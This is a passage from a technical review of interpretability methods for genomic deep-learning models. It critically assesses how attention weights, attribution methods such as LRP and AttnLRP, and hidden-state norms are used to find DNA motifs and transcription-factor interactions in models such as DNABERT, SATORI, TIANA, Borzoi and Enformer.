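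Attention weights also don't measure how much each position contributes to the layer's output. The output is Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, so position j's contribution depends on both its weight and its value vector. A weight of 0.7 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.07, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector corrects for this, but contributions that point in opposite directions can still cancel, and later layers can discard any of them.

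The scores are also not specific to any one prediction. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this point about rollout in image classifiers, where the scores are the same for every class. The problem is greater in Enformer, where thousands of tracks share one set of attention layers, so a bin's high score does not show which tracks the bin matters for, if any.

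### DeepGRN: a window around the highest column sum

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *DeepGRN*, trained a separate network for each of 12 transcription factors. The inputs were 1,000 bases of DNA and measurements of chromatin accessibility along them, plus gene expression and annotations. Convolutions and an LSTM preceded the attention layer. To look for motifs, they did the following for each factor:

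1. Took the bound test sequences and discarded those with a clear accessibility peak, because the network could have classified these without reading the DNA.
2. Computed the column sums of the attention matrix and found the position with the highest one.
3. Cut out 20 bases around that position.
4. Scanned these windows for the factor's known JASPAR motif with FIMO, a program that finds matches to a given PWM.

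They found the right motif for both factors they reported, CTCF and FOXA1. Because FIMO only searches for motifs that the user supplies, this procedure could not have discovered a new one. The main omission is a comparison with windows cut from the same sequences without using attention. Binding sites tend to lie near the centre of a bound region, so windows from the centre would often contain the motif too.

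Chen and colleagues also found that attention in their network tracked the measured binding signal more closely than saliency scores did. However, accessibility was the network's most important input. Removing it reduced the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.21 for removing the DNA sequence. The attention may therefore have mostly followed accessibility, which itself tracks binding.

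### TSProm: attention from the classification token

Surana, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *TSProm*, fine-tuned DNABERT-2, a genomic language model, to recognise promoters that are active only in the brain, liver or testis. For each tissue they trained one model against random non-promoter DNA and another against sequences matched for GC content and repeats. Their motif procedure uses only sequences that the model classified correctly:

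1. Average the attention from CLS to each token over the heads of a layer, and divide by the highest value in the sequence.
2. For each layer, compute how many standard deviations the top token is above the mean. On this basis, they chose layers 5, 6 and 7 together with the last layer.
3. Keep tokens of at least four bases that score above the sequence's mean and more than twice its minimum.
4. Test whether each kept string occurs in more of the positive sequences than chance would explain, using a hypergeometric test and a false discovery rate of 1%. Drop strings with fewer than three instances.
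5. Merge overlapping strings and extract 12 bases on either side of their centres.
6. Build motifs from these windows with MEME and compare them with JASPAR using Tomtom.

Several of these steps increase the risk of false motifs. Dividing by the maximum gives the top token a score of 1 in every sequence, whether its attention was far above the rest or only slightly above. At least one token exceeds the mean unless all are equal, so a sequence without any motif can still supply candidates. The rule for choosing layers gives its highest value to a layer in which one token receives nearly all the attention, but an attention sink produces the same pattern. The hypergeometric test in step 4 depends only on the DNA, so it can show that a string is more common in brain promoters but not that the network uses it.

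For the brain, the model with matched controls yielded 82 motifs. Of these, 69 matched a JASPAR profile, but only 29 matched one from a vertebrate. Many motifs from human and mouse promoters were thus closest to a profile from a plant, fungus or invertebrate. Some of these matches may reflect DNA-binding domains that are similar across species, and others may be due to chance.

Surana and colleagues also ran XSTREME, an ordinary motif discovery program, on the brain promoters. It found 131 motifs, but these covered only 7 of the 19 transcription factors that TSProm found. They see this as a sign that attention selects the tissue-specific factors, and note that only TSProm found MYC, HIF1A and HES6, which have known links to disease. The small overlap could equally mean that many of the 19 are wrong. The high-attention regions contained more experimentally measured binding than the full 3,000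 bases around the start site. But attention was concentrated near the start site, where many factors bind anyway, so the comparison should have used other regions at the same distance from it.

As a further check, Surana and colleagues computed SHAP values, which estimate each token's contribution to the prediction by masking many combinations of tokens. GC-rich tokens and tokens resembling the HES6 motif also scored highly by this measure. This is better evidence that the model uses such sequences, though they describe their results as associations that still need to be tested experimentally.

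### DeepVRegulome: 136 of 190 factors

*DeepVRegulome* has the largest set of attention-based motifs. It fine-tuned a separate copy of DNABERT for each protein or histone mark, to distinguish 301-base sequences centred on binding peaks from random stretches of the genome, and kept the 462 models with an accuracy above 85%. It took candidate motifs from short strings that occur more often in bound sequences and from stretches of high attention. It then used Tomtom to compare the motifs with JASPAR's 2024 release, at a q-value cutoff of 0.05.

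Of the 190 transcription factors with their own JASPAR entry, 136 (72%) had a motif that matched it. Another 17 had a motif that matched the entry of a close relative, and the remaining 37 had neither. This is a high success rate for a fully automatic procedure. It shows that the procedure as a whole often recovers the right motif, but it is much weaker evidence about attention.

The first problem is that the candidates do not come from attention alone. Counting enriched strings in binding peaks is itself a motif discovery method and needs no neural network. Peaks centred on a factor's binding sites are also the easiest sequences for such methods. An ordinary motif finder might have recovered as many of the 190 motifs from the same sequences, but the study did not test one. It also lacks a control with an untrained network, which would show how much of the result depends on what the models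 learned.

The motifs may also match known profiles too easily. Together, 402 of the models matched 2,256 of the 2,346 profiles in JASPAR, a collection that also covers plants, insects and fungi. Among 65 models for proteins that mostly do not recognise DNA sequences themselves, 60 produced JASPAR matches, and all 60 matched CTCF. The study interprets this as a sign that DNA-binding factors recruit the other proteins to their sites, which is possible. But if almost any model yields a CTCF-like motif, finding one in the CTCF model means little. To interpret the 72% figure, we would need to know how often a model matches the profile of a randomly chosen factor. The figure would be impressive if that happened 10% of the time, but not if it happened 60% of the time.

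The published test also doesn't include removing a recovered motif to see whether the prediction changes. The closest experiments in the study are a few example mutations. One changed a G to a C in an ETS1 site, which lowered the attention there and reduced the predicted probability of binding from 0.99 to 0.31. The drop in probability is good evidence that the model uses this base, with or without the attention map.

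### Direct comparisons on DNA

Consens, Papernot and colleagues (2023), in *Transforming Genomic Interpretability*, tested attention by mutating the positions it ranks highest. They fine-tuned DNABERT to classify promoters and enhancers from up to 200 bases, and took 500 test sequences from each class. They ranked the positions by summed attention, by rollout, by a gradient method and by several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They then replaced up to 20 top-ranked bases with random other bases and measured the model's accuracy. These are the results for the two classes that the models had learned best:

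| | Unchanged | Top 20 by LRP | Top 20 by attention | All bases random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters (labelled TATA) | 96.8% | 81.4% | 85.4% | 30.6% |
| Enhancers | 87.6% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 38.6% |

For promoters, mutating the positions with the most attention did no more damage than mutating random positions. For enhancers, attention came close to LRP. The LRP figures come from the better of two versions, and differences of 4 and 2 percentage points are small for 500 sequences, so this is weak evidence that LRP is superior. There is stronger evidence that attention can work reasonably well on one task and fail on another with the same architecture.

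LRP is a form of output attribution that passes the prediction back through the network, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to a unit with a relevance of 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.4. Attention complicates this rule because the layer multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. A newer version, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the factors of such a product. Unlike accumulated attention, the resulting scores take account of the value vectors and refer to a chosen prediction.

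Kurth and colleagues adapted AttnLRP to DNABERT-2, which required rules for two components that the original did not cover. One is a term that adjusts attention according to distance, and the other is a feed-forward layer in which one branch multiplies another. They applied the equal split in both. They then compared the results with ordinary LRP on a convolutional network trained for the same task:

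| | Human promoters | Fruit fly enhancers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sequences | 36,131 | 6,914 |
| Sequence length (bases) | 251 | 2,142 (median) |
| Accuracy, DNABERT-2 | 94% | 78% |
| Accuracy, convolutional network | 84.6% | 77% |
| Gini index, DNABERT-2 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Gini index, convolutional network | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The Gini index measures how unevenly relevance is spread over tokens or bases, and a higher value means fewer of them hold most of it. DNABERT-2's explanations were thus more diffuse for the short promoters and more concentrated for the long enhancers.

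Kurth and colleagues also replaced the most relevant 1% to 50% of the sequence. When they used unknown or complementary bases, DNABERT-2's prediction generally fell further than the convolutional network's, although for enhancers the convolutional network was more sensitive to the first few changes. Replacing the least relevant parts, up to 20% of the sequence, had little effect on either model. The difference between replacing the most and least relevant parts supports the explanations better than the difference between the models does, because one model may be more fragile than the other.

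TF-MoDISco clusters high-relevance stretches of sequence into motifs. Every pattern it produced from DNABERT-2 had a match in JASPAR. For promoters, the patterns were mainly GC boxes (short GC-rich sites), and this may partly reflect the higher GC content of the positive sequences.

The study shows that AttnLRP works about as well on DNABERT-2 as LRP does on a convolutional network. Because the baselines did not include raw attention or rollout, the study does not show whether AttnLRP finds motifs that attention would miss.

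Output attributions can also be unreliable on DNA. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, compared five methods, none based on attention, on three models that began as genomic language models and were used to predict the binding of five transcription factors. The average rank correlation between any two methods' scores was below 0.4. The median overlap between the highest-scoring stretch in each sequence and the annotated binding site was above half for CTCF with every method on one of the models, Nucleotide Transformer v3. It was close to zero for SP1, which binds GC-rich sites, and TBP, which binds AT-rich sites. Disagreement between attention and one of these methods therefore does not show that attention is wrong.

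### Attention as a cheap screen

Accumulated attention is easiest to justify as a way to choose which positions to examine further. A single run of the model scores every position, whereas full *in silico* mutagenesis requires three altered sequences per base, or 1,800 runs for a 600-base input and 589,824 for Enformer's input. *Central Dogma Transformer* (2026) describes using attention for exploration and gradients to identify the positions critical to the prediction. One of its attention peaks fell in an intron of the gene *CSMD2* that contains annotated regulatory elements.

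Attention saves much less computation when compared with gradients, which need only one forward and one backward pass and are computed for a specific output. *Transformer models in genomics*, a recent review, describes attention as computationally light and intuitive but considers gradient methods more faithful to the model. Attention is most useful as a screen when the question is about the attention layers themselves, such as which heads respond to a motif, or when a researcher combines its shortlist with those from other methods.

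When attention is used to shortlist positions for a later test, that test will remove false positives, but it can't recover important positions that the shortlist missed. In AlphaGenome, for example, a motif can affect the output through the skip connections without receiving any attention. One way to measure the loss is to run full mutagenesis on a small sample of sequences and count how many of the important bases attention would have shortlisted. If the top 10% of positions by attention contain 70% of the important bases, the shortlist leaves a tenth as many positions to test but misses 30% of those bases. If they contain about 10%, attention is no better than choosing positions at random.

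Consens and colleagues found that, for enhancers, mutating the top 10% of positions by attention caused 74% of the accuracy loss that randomising the whole sequence did, but for promoters it caused only 17%.

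## Inferring motif partnerships from attention between positions

A column sum shows how much attention a position receives but not where the attention comes from. Some methods keep the individual weights and treat a large αᵢⱼ as a link between positions i and j. If one filter detects a motif at i and another detects a different motif at j, a strong link might mean that the transcription factors that bind these motifs cooperate. Many factors do cooperate. GATA1 and TAL1 bind as a complex to sites with a nearly fixed spacing, while other pairs can bind at a wide range of spacings, as Li, Han and Glass describe in *TIANA* (2024).

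### How SATORI turns weights into pairs of proteins

Ullah and Ben-Hur introduced SATORI in 2021 for networks in which an attention layer follows one convolutional layer. Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, describe the current version:

1. Build a PWM for each filter from the windows that exceed 65% of its maximum activation, and name the filter after its top Tomtom match.
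2. For each pair of positions, take the maximum attention weight over the heads.
3. Keep the weights above the mean. The original version used a fixed cutoff.
4. Assign each remaining weight to the filters that are active at the two positions.
5. For each pair of filters, use the Mann-Whitney U test to compare the weights in positive sequences with those in a background set. The background is the negative examples if the network makes one yes-or-no prediction, and shuffled sequences if it makes several.
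6. Report the significant pairs under the names from step 1.

The Mann-Whitney test is based on how often a value from one group exceeds a value from the other. If a filter pair has weights of 0.30, 0.22 and 0.18 in positives and 0.20, 0.05 and 0.04 in the background, the positive weight is higher in 8 of the 9 comparisons. Chance would produce a result at least this lopsided in the same direction 10% of the time. With 3,000 values in each group, the p-value is about 0.00006 even if the positive weight is higher in only 53% of comparisons, so a tiny p-value may reflect a weak link in a large dataset.

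A high attention weight between two motifs also may not be specific to that pair. In the attention maps that Jabeen and Ben-Hur show for simulated DNA, the planted motifs appear as vertical lines, which means that positions throughout the sequence attend to them. Suppose the weight from motif A to motif B is 0.3. If the average weight from all positions to B is also 0.3, A has no special link with B. If the average is 0.02, the weight from A is 15 times as high as expected. SATORI does not distinguish these cases, because it compares the weight with those for the same filter pair in other sequences, not with those from other positions in the same sequence.

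### False partners

Filters often capture only part of a motif or match the wrong protein, and an error in either filter's name makes the pair wrong. If 70% of filters are named correctly and the errors are independent, both names are correct in only 49% of pairs.

Naming errors can also make one binding site look like a pair of cooperating proteins. Suppose one filter detects CAC and another detects GTG, the two halves of CACGTG, and Tomtom matches the first to protein X and the second to protein Y. If the attention layer combines the halves, the attention weight between them is high wherever the whole site occurs. SATORI may then report that X and Y cooperate, even though a third protein binds the site alone. The constant distance between the halves would make the false partnership look more convincing.

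Even correctly named motifs can co-occur without cooperating. Motifs co-occur if they appear in the same sequences more often than chance predicts, and cooperate if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, enhancers active in the liver may contain motifs for several liver factors that each act independently, and a network that recognises such enhancers can learn to attend to all of these motifs.

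Whether effects add up depends on the scale. If a network predicts binding with log-odds of −4 and each of two motifs adds 2, the probability is 0.02 with neither motif, 0.12 with one and 0.50 with both. Together the motifs raise the probability by 0.48, more than twice the sum of their separate effects (0.20), but they do not interact on the log-odds scale. Nagai and colleagues warn that apparent interactions can be aggregated additive effects of this kind.

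### Testing SATORI on planted pairs

Nobody has a complete list of cooperating factors for real DNA, so Jabeen and Ben-Hur planted pairs of JASPAR motifs in random sequences. Each dataset had 60,000 sequences of 300 bases, half of them positive. A positive sequence contained three interacting pairs, with 8 to 15 bases between partners. A negative sequence contained one to three motifs from the same pool, at least 40 bases apart. The three versions of the task differed in the number of motifs and pairs:

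| Motifs | Interacting pairs | Possible pairs | Share that interact | F1 from listing every possible pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 190 | 21% | 0.35 |
| 25 | 60 | 300 | 20% | 0.33 |
| 30 | 80 | 435 | 18% | 0.31 |

Precision is the share of reported pairs that are correct, and recall is the share of true pairs that the method reports. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The last column of the table gives a baseline with a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of pairs that interact.

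A network can solve this classification task without learning which motifs are partners. Every positive sequence has six planted motifs and no negative has more than three, so counting motifs would separate the classes. Checking whether any two motifs lie within 15 bases of each other would also work, because motifs in the negatives are always far apart. A harder test would plant the wrong partners side by side in the negatives.

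Jabeen and Ben-Hur trained a basic network, which sends the attention output to a fully connected layer, and a deep network, which adds a block of convolutional layers after the attention layer. They generated three datasets for each version, trained each network three times per dataset and kept the run with the best validation accuracy. The deep network classified sequences more accurately but recovered interactions slightly less well. Accuracy in both classification and interaction recovery fell as the number of pairs increased.

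### The entropy penalty

The main novelty is a penalty on diffuse attention. The training loss becomes

L = L_c + λ · L_e

L_e = −Σₖ (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ A⁽ᵏ⁾ᵢⱼ log A⁽ᵏ⁾ᵢⱼ

where L_c is the ordinary classification loss, A⁽ᵏ⁾ is the attention matrix of head k and n is the number of positions. L_e is the average entropy of a head's rows, summed over heads. If pooling reduces 300 bases to 75 positions, a query that attends equally to all of them contributes an entropy of log 75 ≈ 4.3, using natural logarithms. A query that divides its attention between two positions contributes 0.69, and one that attends to a single position contributes 0. With λ = 0.01, moving every query in one head from 75 positions to two lowers the loss by about 0.036. For comparison, guessing at random gives a classification loss of 0.69.

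The penalty split the attention weights into two clear groups, low and high, which made the cutoff easy to choose. It improved precision and usually recall, but sometimes slightly lowered classification accuracy. Values of λ between 0.001 and 0.01 gave similarly sparse maps.

Sparse attention can still be wrong. For example, a head in which every query attends only to an attention sink has an entropy of zero, the best possible value. In the simulations, the sparse maps highlighted the planted motifs, but Jabeen and Ben-Hur chose λ by F1 score on a separate simulated dataset. This can't be done on real DNA without a list of true pairs.

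### Attribution over attention, and DFIM

Raw weights do not show whether a link affects the prediction. An alternative is to apply integrated gradients, an output attribution method, to the attention matrix itself:

Attr(A⁽ᵏ⁾) = (A⁽ᵏ⁾ / m) ⊙ Σᵢ ∂F(iA / m) / ∂A⁽ᵏ⁾

Here F is the prediction as a function of all the heads' attention A, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and i runs from 1 to m. The procedure scales the attention up from near zero to its actual value in m steps, averages the gradient over those steps, and multiplies the average by the actual attention weight. If the prediction were 3a₁ + 0·a₂, with weights a₁ = 0.2 and a₂ = 0.7, the attributions would be 0.6 and 0, whereas raw attention would rank the second link higher. One weakness is that the scaled matrices are artificial. Softmax rows always add up to 1, but with the 20 steps that Jabeen and Ben-Hur used, each row of the first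 matrix adds up to 0.05.

They also tested DFIM (Deep Feature Interaction Maps), from *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*. DFIM computes an output attribution for a target motif, mutates a source motif and computes the target's attribution again. The interaction score is the change in attribution, so a fall from 2 to 0.5 gives a score of 1.5. DFIM does not need an attention layer. Its original tests used a purely convolutional network, in which nearby GATA1 and TAL1 motifs had several strong interaction scores.

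On the main simulated datasets, raw attention and attribution over attention performed about equally well. With the entropy penalty, both outperformed DFIM. Raw attention was about five times as fast as attribution over attention for the deep network, and more than 100 times as fast as DFIM. But DFIM's lower score may partly reflect the simulation. If the network had learned only to recognise crowded motifs, it would contain no interactions specific to the planted pairs, and an accurate method should not report any.

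The absolute scores are low. The basic network had an average F1 of 0.33 on the 60-pair task, the same as listing all 300 possible pairs. SATORI's list is probably much shorter, and a precision of 0.9 with a recall of 0.2 (12 of the 60 pairs found) would give the same F1. But F1 always lies between precision and recall, so at least one of them was no higher than 0.33. Adding an LSTM before the attention layer raised the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.96 but F1 only to 0.36, so high classification accuracy is poor evidence that the reported partners are correct.

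### Loading known motifs into the filters

Jabeen and Ben-Hur also tried fixing the filters to known motifs, which removes the need to identify the motif each filter detects. They tested this on 1,500-base sequences with 40 motifs from distinct JASPAR clusters and 80 interacting pairs, placing the motifs within windows of 8 to 80 bases. Fixed filters recovered interactions more accurately than trained ones but lowered classification accuracy. Attribution over attention was less consistent here and sometimes did worse than raw attention.

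This simulation favours pre-loaded filters because the planted motifs come from the same database as the filters. Real DNA may contain motifs that the database lacks. Still, the improvement suggests that naming errors account for part of SATORI's low scores.

### What SATORI finds in real DNA

Jabeen and Ben-Hur then trained the networks to predict chromatin accessibility in human promoters and across the genome of the plant *Arabidopsis*. The table gives the mean AUROC:

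| | Human promoters | *Arabidopsis* |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 20,613 | 80,000 |
| Samples to predict | 164 | 36 |
| Basic network | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Basic network with penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Deep network | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Deep network with penalty | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Pre-loaded filters with penalty | 0.81 | 0.79 |

In human promoters, the penalty increased the number of interactions SATORI reported, and pre-loaded filters increased it much further. In *Arabidopsis*, some networks yielded more interactions without the penalty. Jabeen and Ben-Hur think the larger dataset let SATORI find interactions despite noisier attention. In a third dataset, with 4,327 *Arabidopsis* enhancers and ten times as many negatives, the penalty usually increased the number of interactions, but pre-loaded filters did relatively poorly.

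These counts do not measure accuracy, since a method can report more pairs by making more mistakes. For the human promoters, Jabeen and Ben-Hur also looked up the reported pairs in a database of physical protein interactions. Pre-loaded filters had the most matches, but they had also produced far more pairs, so more should match by chance. Retraining on shuffled labels would show how many pairs SATORI reports when there are none to find.

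Every method found one pair in the protein database, SP7 and KDM2B. SP7 is best known for its role in bone-forming cells, but the 164 samples came from many tissues, so the filter probably represents the GC-rich motif that the whole SP family shares. KDM2B also binds GC-rich DNA, which is common in promoters, so co-occurrence alone could explain the link.

### TIANA and GLIFAC

TIANA has 448 fixed filters, made from 224 clusters of JASPAR motifs and their reverse complements. It learns to distinguish experimental peaks, usually 200 bases long, from random noncoding DNA, and scores motif pairs by attribution over attention. Before the Mann-Whitney test, it discards positives with a predicted probability below 0.7 and negatives above 0.3. It then corrects for testing 25,200 pairs, counting each cluster with itself, so a pair needs an uncorrected p-value below 4 × 10⁻⁹ to pass the corrected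 p-value cutoff of 0.0001.

Li and colleagues compared TIANA with SATORI on DNA regions that both GATA1 and TAL1 bind. In earlier experiments, the two motifs were 7 to 9 bases apart in about three quarters of such regions. TIANA had active filters for both motifs at that distance in 68% of regions, and SATORI did in 8%. The difference is strong evidence that fixed filters help locate known motifs, but the comparison hardly tests attention, because the percentages depend on which filters are active.

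The fixed filters may also be partly responsible for the spacing. Li and colleagues describe the TAL1 site as a half-site that can be as short as three or four bases. Four fixed bases occur about once in 256 positions, which is too often to meet the p-value threshold of 0.0001 that TIANA requires for an active motif, so the TAL1 filter must match other bases too. If these include part of the neighbouring GATA site, the two filters will tend to be active at a fixed distance from each other.

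TIANA's own simulation does not require cooperation either. Positive sequences contained both motifs of a pair and negatives contained exactly one, so a network could classify them by counting motifs. TIANA recovered all three planted pairs and classified the sequences nearly perfectly.

The random background also makes it hard to separate cooperation from co-occurrence. In regions that the factor PU.1 binds, every top pair included a motif from PU.1's family. Li and colleagues take this to mean that PU.1 depends mainly on its own motif. But the experiment selected regions bound by PU.1, so its motif distinguishes them from random DNA, and almost any motif that is common near it could form a significant pair with it. A more informative comparison used two sets of enhancers from mouse macrophages, one activated and one repressed by an immune stimulus. In agreement with earlier experiments,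 the motif pair for the p65-p50 form of NF-κB had higher attributions in activated enhancers, and the pair for two copies of p50 had higher ones in repressed enhancers.

*Uncovering Motif Interactions from Convolutional-Attention Networks for Genomics* (Ghotra, Lee and Koo, 2021) reports that, on synthetic data, individual attention maps were noisy and gave many false interactions whatever the network's design. Its method, GLIFAC (Global Interactions via Filter Activity Correlations), instead looks for correlations between filter activities across many sequences, and it recovered interactions reliably in a wide range of networks. Pooling sequences removes noise that differs from one to the next, but not the effect of co-occurrence, because two motifs that often appear together also have correlated activities. GLIFAC also does not solve the naming problem, which TIANA avoids, though TIANA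 still starts from the attention on each sequence.

An interaction may also be missing from the attention map. *Under which circumstances do genomic neural networks learn motifs and their interactions?* simulated more than 1,000 sets of motif rules and found that most types of network could learn interactions, including those without attention layers. So a network with an attention layer may store an interaction outside that layer. In Jabeen and Ben-Hur's deep network with the penalty, for example, a bypass carries the filter activations around the attention layer.

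### Borzoi: attention and gene structure

*Predicting RNA-seq coverage from DNA sequence* (Linder, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) introduced Borzoi, a model that takes in 524,000 bases and predicts the amount of RNA that sequencing detects along each gene. Its attention maps have a resolution of 128 bases, so they link regions rather than individual motifs. The paper's supplement describes square blocks in the maps that line up with genes, because positions within a gene attend mostly to one another. The maps also have vertical stripes at peaks of H3K4me3, a histone mark typical of active promoters.

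The Borzoi team tested this pattern by measuring the average attention that H3K4me3 peaks, exons and polyadenylation sites received in 256 held-out regions. They compared it with the average attention to four times as many background regions of the same size that overlapped none of these features. Attention to the features was higher, with p-values below 10⁻¹².

The background matched the features in size but not in GC content or distance from genes. Promoters and exons tend to be richer in G and C than the DNA between genes, so the result does not show that Borzoi attends to them because of their function. Regions from the same input also share a fixed total of attention, so they are not independent and the p-values are probably too small.

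The changes to individual genes are better evidence. When the team mutated the signal at the end of one exon of the gene *SRSF11*, attention to that signal and predicted RNA over the exon both fell. The start of the next exon attended to the next usable exon end instead. The rest of the sequence was unchanged, so GC content or position cannot explain the switch. The switch suggests that Borzoi has learned which splice signals can pair up. Shuffling 256 bases around one of the gene's start sites also reduced both attention and predicted RNA.

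These experiments change the DNA, and the change can affect attention and the prediction separately. To show that the prediction depends on the link, one would have to alter the attention weight and keep the DNA the same.

The attention gradient can also recover detail inside a 128-base bin. The method sums the attention in one region of the map and computes how each input base affects the total. Around the *SRSF11* start site, the gradients highlighted patterns resembling the motifs of FOXO, SPI and SP factors. *In silico* mutagenesis gave similar results.

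Comparing attention between networks with different training histories is also useful. *Predicting dynamic expression patterns in budding yeast* visualised attention around two yeast genes in a genomic language model, a version of that model fine-tuned to predict gene expression, and a baseline that started from random weights. Structure that also appears in the baseline cannot be due to pretraining.

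### Central Dogma Transformer III and CTCF sites

*Central Dogma Transformer III* (Ota, 2026) reports an overlap between attention and CTCF binding sites. The model predicts how silencing a gene changes RNA and surface proteins in K562 cells, a human leukaemia cell line. One attention layer links each of 2,361 genes to 896 bins of DNA covering about 115,000 bases around the silenced gene.

For each silenced gene, Ota took the 10% of bins with the most attention and counted the CTCF sites in them. If 3 of 4 sites fall in these bins, the enrichment is 0.75 / 0.10 = 7.5. The highest possible value is 10. The average over 27 genes was 8.59, and 14 genes reached 10. In total, 104 of the 122 CTCF sites fell in the high-attention bins. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, because the five genes held out from training averaged 8.8.

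A permutation test gave a p-value below 0.001, though Ota does not say what it shuffled. If it moved the high-attention bins to random places, it shows only that attention is not random with respect to CTCF sites. That result would be easy to get here, because the DNA input consists of hidden states from Enformer, which was trained partly on measurements of CTCF binding. Enformer's output head uses a single layer to convert the same 3,072 numbers per bin into binding predictions. Ota argues that the overlap emerged without any training on chromatin structure, but that is true only of the layers added on top of Enformer.

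A fairer baseline would feed the same Enformer hidden states to an untrained copy of the new layers. If its enrichment were also around 8, the new training would have contributed little. Ota compares the model with its predecessor, which did not predict proteins and had an enrichment of 6.6. The increase may mean that protein measurements sharpened the attention, but it does not show how much of the predecessor's enrichment came from Enformer.

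Ota also used Hi-C, an experiment that measures contacts between parts of the genome, to check whether the attended DNA physically touches the promoter. The 20 bins with the most attention had on average 1.30 times as much contact as 20 random bins, and the ratio exceeded 1 for 16 of 25 genes. One test gave a p-value of 0.020, while a permutation test gave 0.088, which Ota calls marginal.

The average overstates the effect, because a gene with double the contact raises the sum of the ratios by 1, while a gene with half the contact lowers it by only 0.5. The geometric mean, which treats doubling and halving equally, is 1.16. A two-sided Wilcoxon test on the logarithms of Ota's ratios gives a p-value of about 0.15. Contact also falls steeply with distance along the DNA, so bins near the promoter would score well whatever they contained. Comparing each high-attention bin with other bins at the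 same distance from the promoter would remove this advantage.

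## Scoring positions by the norm of their hidden states

Every layer has hidden states, so researchers can compute norms in any network, including convolutional ones without attention. The term "norm-based" covers at least three quantities, and the same position can score high on one and low on another. The raw norm is the length of a position's hidden state. The shift norm is the length of the change in that state when someone alters the input. The value-weighted norm is the length of the vector that attention carries from one position to another.

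### The raw norm

The raw norm of a hidden state h is ‖h‖ = √(Σ h²), where the sum runs over its d entries, or channels. The reasoning is simplest in an early convolutional layer. If a motif activates three filters at 6, 3 and 2 and leaves the rest at zero, the norm at that position is 7. A stretch of background that activates one filter at 1 has a norm of 1. Getting from norms to a motif takes six steps:

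1. Run held-out sequences and matched controls through the model, and record the hidden states at one fixed place in the network.
2. Compute the norm at every position that represents DNA.
3. Set a cutoff from the controls, such as the value that 1% of control positions exceed, and keep the positions above it.
4. Cut out the bases behind each of these positions.
5. Align the windows with a motif discovery program such as MEME, since a high norm does not show where in the window the pattern starts.
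6. Compare the resulting PWMs with JASPAR using Tomtom.

Unlike column sums of attention, norms have no fixed total, which is an advantage because a sequence without motifs can then yield zero windows.

The main weakness of norm scores is that they ignore the direction of the hidden state. Suppose one channel responds to AGATAA and another to CACGTG. The hidden states (5, 0) and (0, 5) both have a norm of 5, so the windows for the two motifs are grouped together. If the output head adds the first channel and subtracts the second, one motif raises the prediction by 5 and the other lowers it by 5, despite their equal norms. Clustering the hidden states by direction before the alignment step would separate the motifs, but the method would then rely mostly on direction rather than the norm.

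The norm can also miss a motif that affects few channels. Suppose 1,024 channels vary independently in background DNA, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The background norm is then about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A motif that adds 5 to a single channel raises that channel by five standard deviations, but it raises the norm only to about 32.4, or by about half a standard deviation.

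### Layer normalisation can make every norm the same

Transformers repeatedly rescale their hidden states to keep the numbers in a workable range. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean μ of a state's channels and divides by their standard deviation σ:

y = (h − μ) / σ

*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that subtracting a vector's mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ always gives a norm of √d, where d is the number of channels. The variance σ² is the average of the d squared deviations, so they add up to dσ². Dividing by σ² leaves d, whose square root is the norm. For example, (3, 1, −1, −3) and (30, 10, −10, −30) both become (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34), which has a norm of 2. In a model with 1,024 channels, every position would have a norm of 32, so ranking positions by norm would reflect only rounding errors.

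Most models also learn a gain g and a shift s for each channel. With these, the formula in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) is equivalent to

y = g ⊙ (h − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + s

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The norms can now differ, because, as *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) explains, unequal gains stretch the sphere of possible outputs into an ellipsoid. But the differences depend on which channels have large gains. Without gains, (3, 1, −1, −3) and (1, 3, −3, −1) both end up with a norm of 2. With a gain of 3 on the first channel only, their norms become 4.3 and 2.4. The first state scores higher because its large entry happens to be in that channel, although both states contain numbers of the same size.

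The place of measurement therefore matters a great deal. In BERT-style models such as DNABERT, normalisation comes after each block, so the hidden states between blocks have already had their lengths reset, apart from the effect of gains and shifts. Most recent language models, and Enformer's transformer, normalise the input to each block instead:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + F(norm(hₗ))

Nothing normalises the running sum hₗ, known as the residual stream, so its norm can vary freely. Each block F receives only the normalised copy. With RMSNorm, a common variant that divides by the norm without subtracting the mean, doubling hₗ does not change the block's output, but it does reduce how far that output can turn the running sum. An addition of norm 5 at right angles turns a state of norm 10 by 27 degrees, but a state of norm 100 by only 3 degrees. A large raw norm in such a model therefore means that later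 blocks can't easily change that position's state, but it doesn't measure how important the position is to the prediction.

Software often returns the last hidden state after a final normalisation and the earlier ones without it. A sudden change in the norms at the last layer may be due only to this normalisation.

### The norm of a change

The shift norm compares the hidden states for two inputs. To score base j of a sequence x, one can average over the three possible substitutions:

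sⱼ = ⅓ Σ_b ‖hⱼ(x with base b at j) − hⱼ(x)‖

The steps for selecting, aligning and matching windows are then the same as for the raw norm. The shift norm detects changes in direction that the raw norm misses. If a mutation turns the state (3, 4) into (4, 3), the raw norm stays at 5 but the shift norm is 1.41. When both states have a norm of √d, the squared shift norm equals 2d(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them, so it is proportional to the cosine distance.

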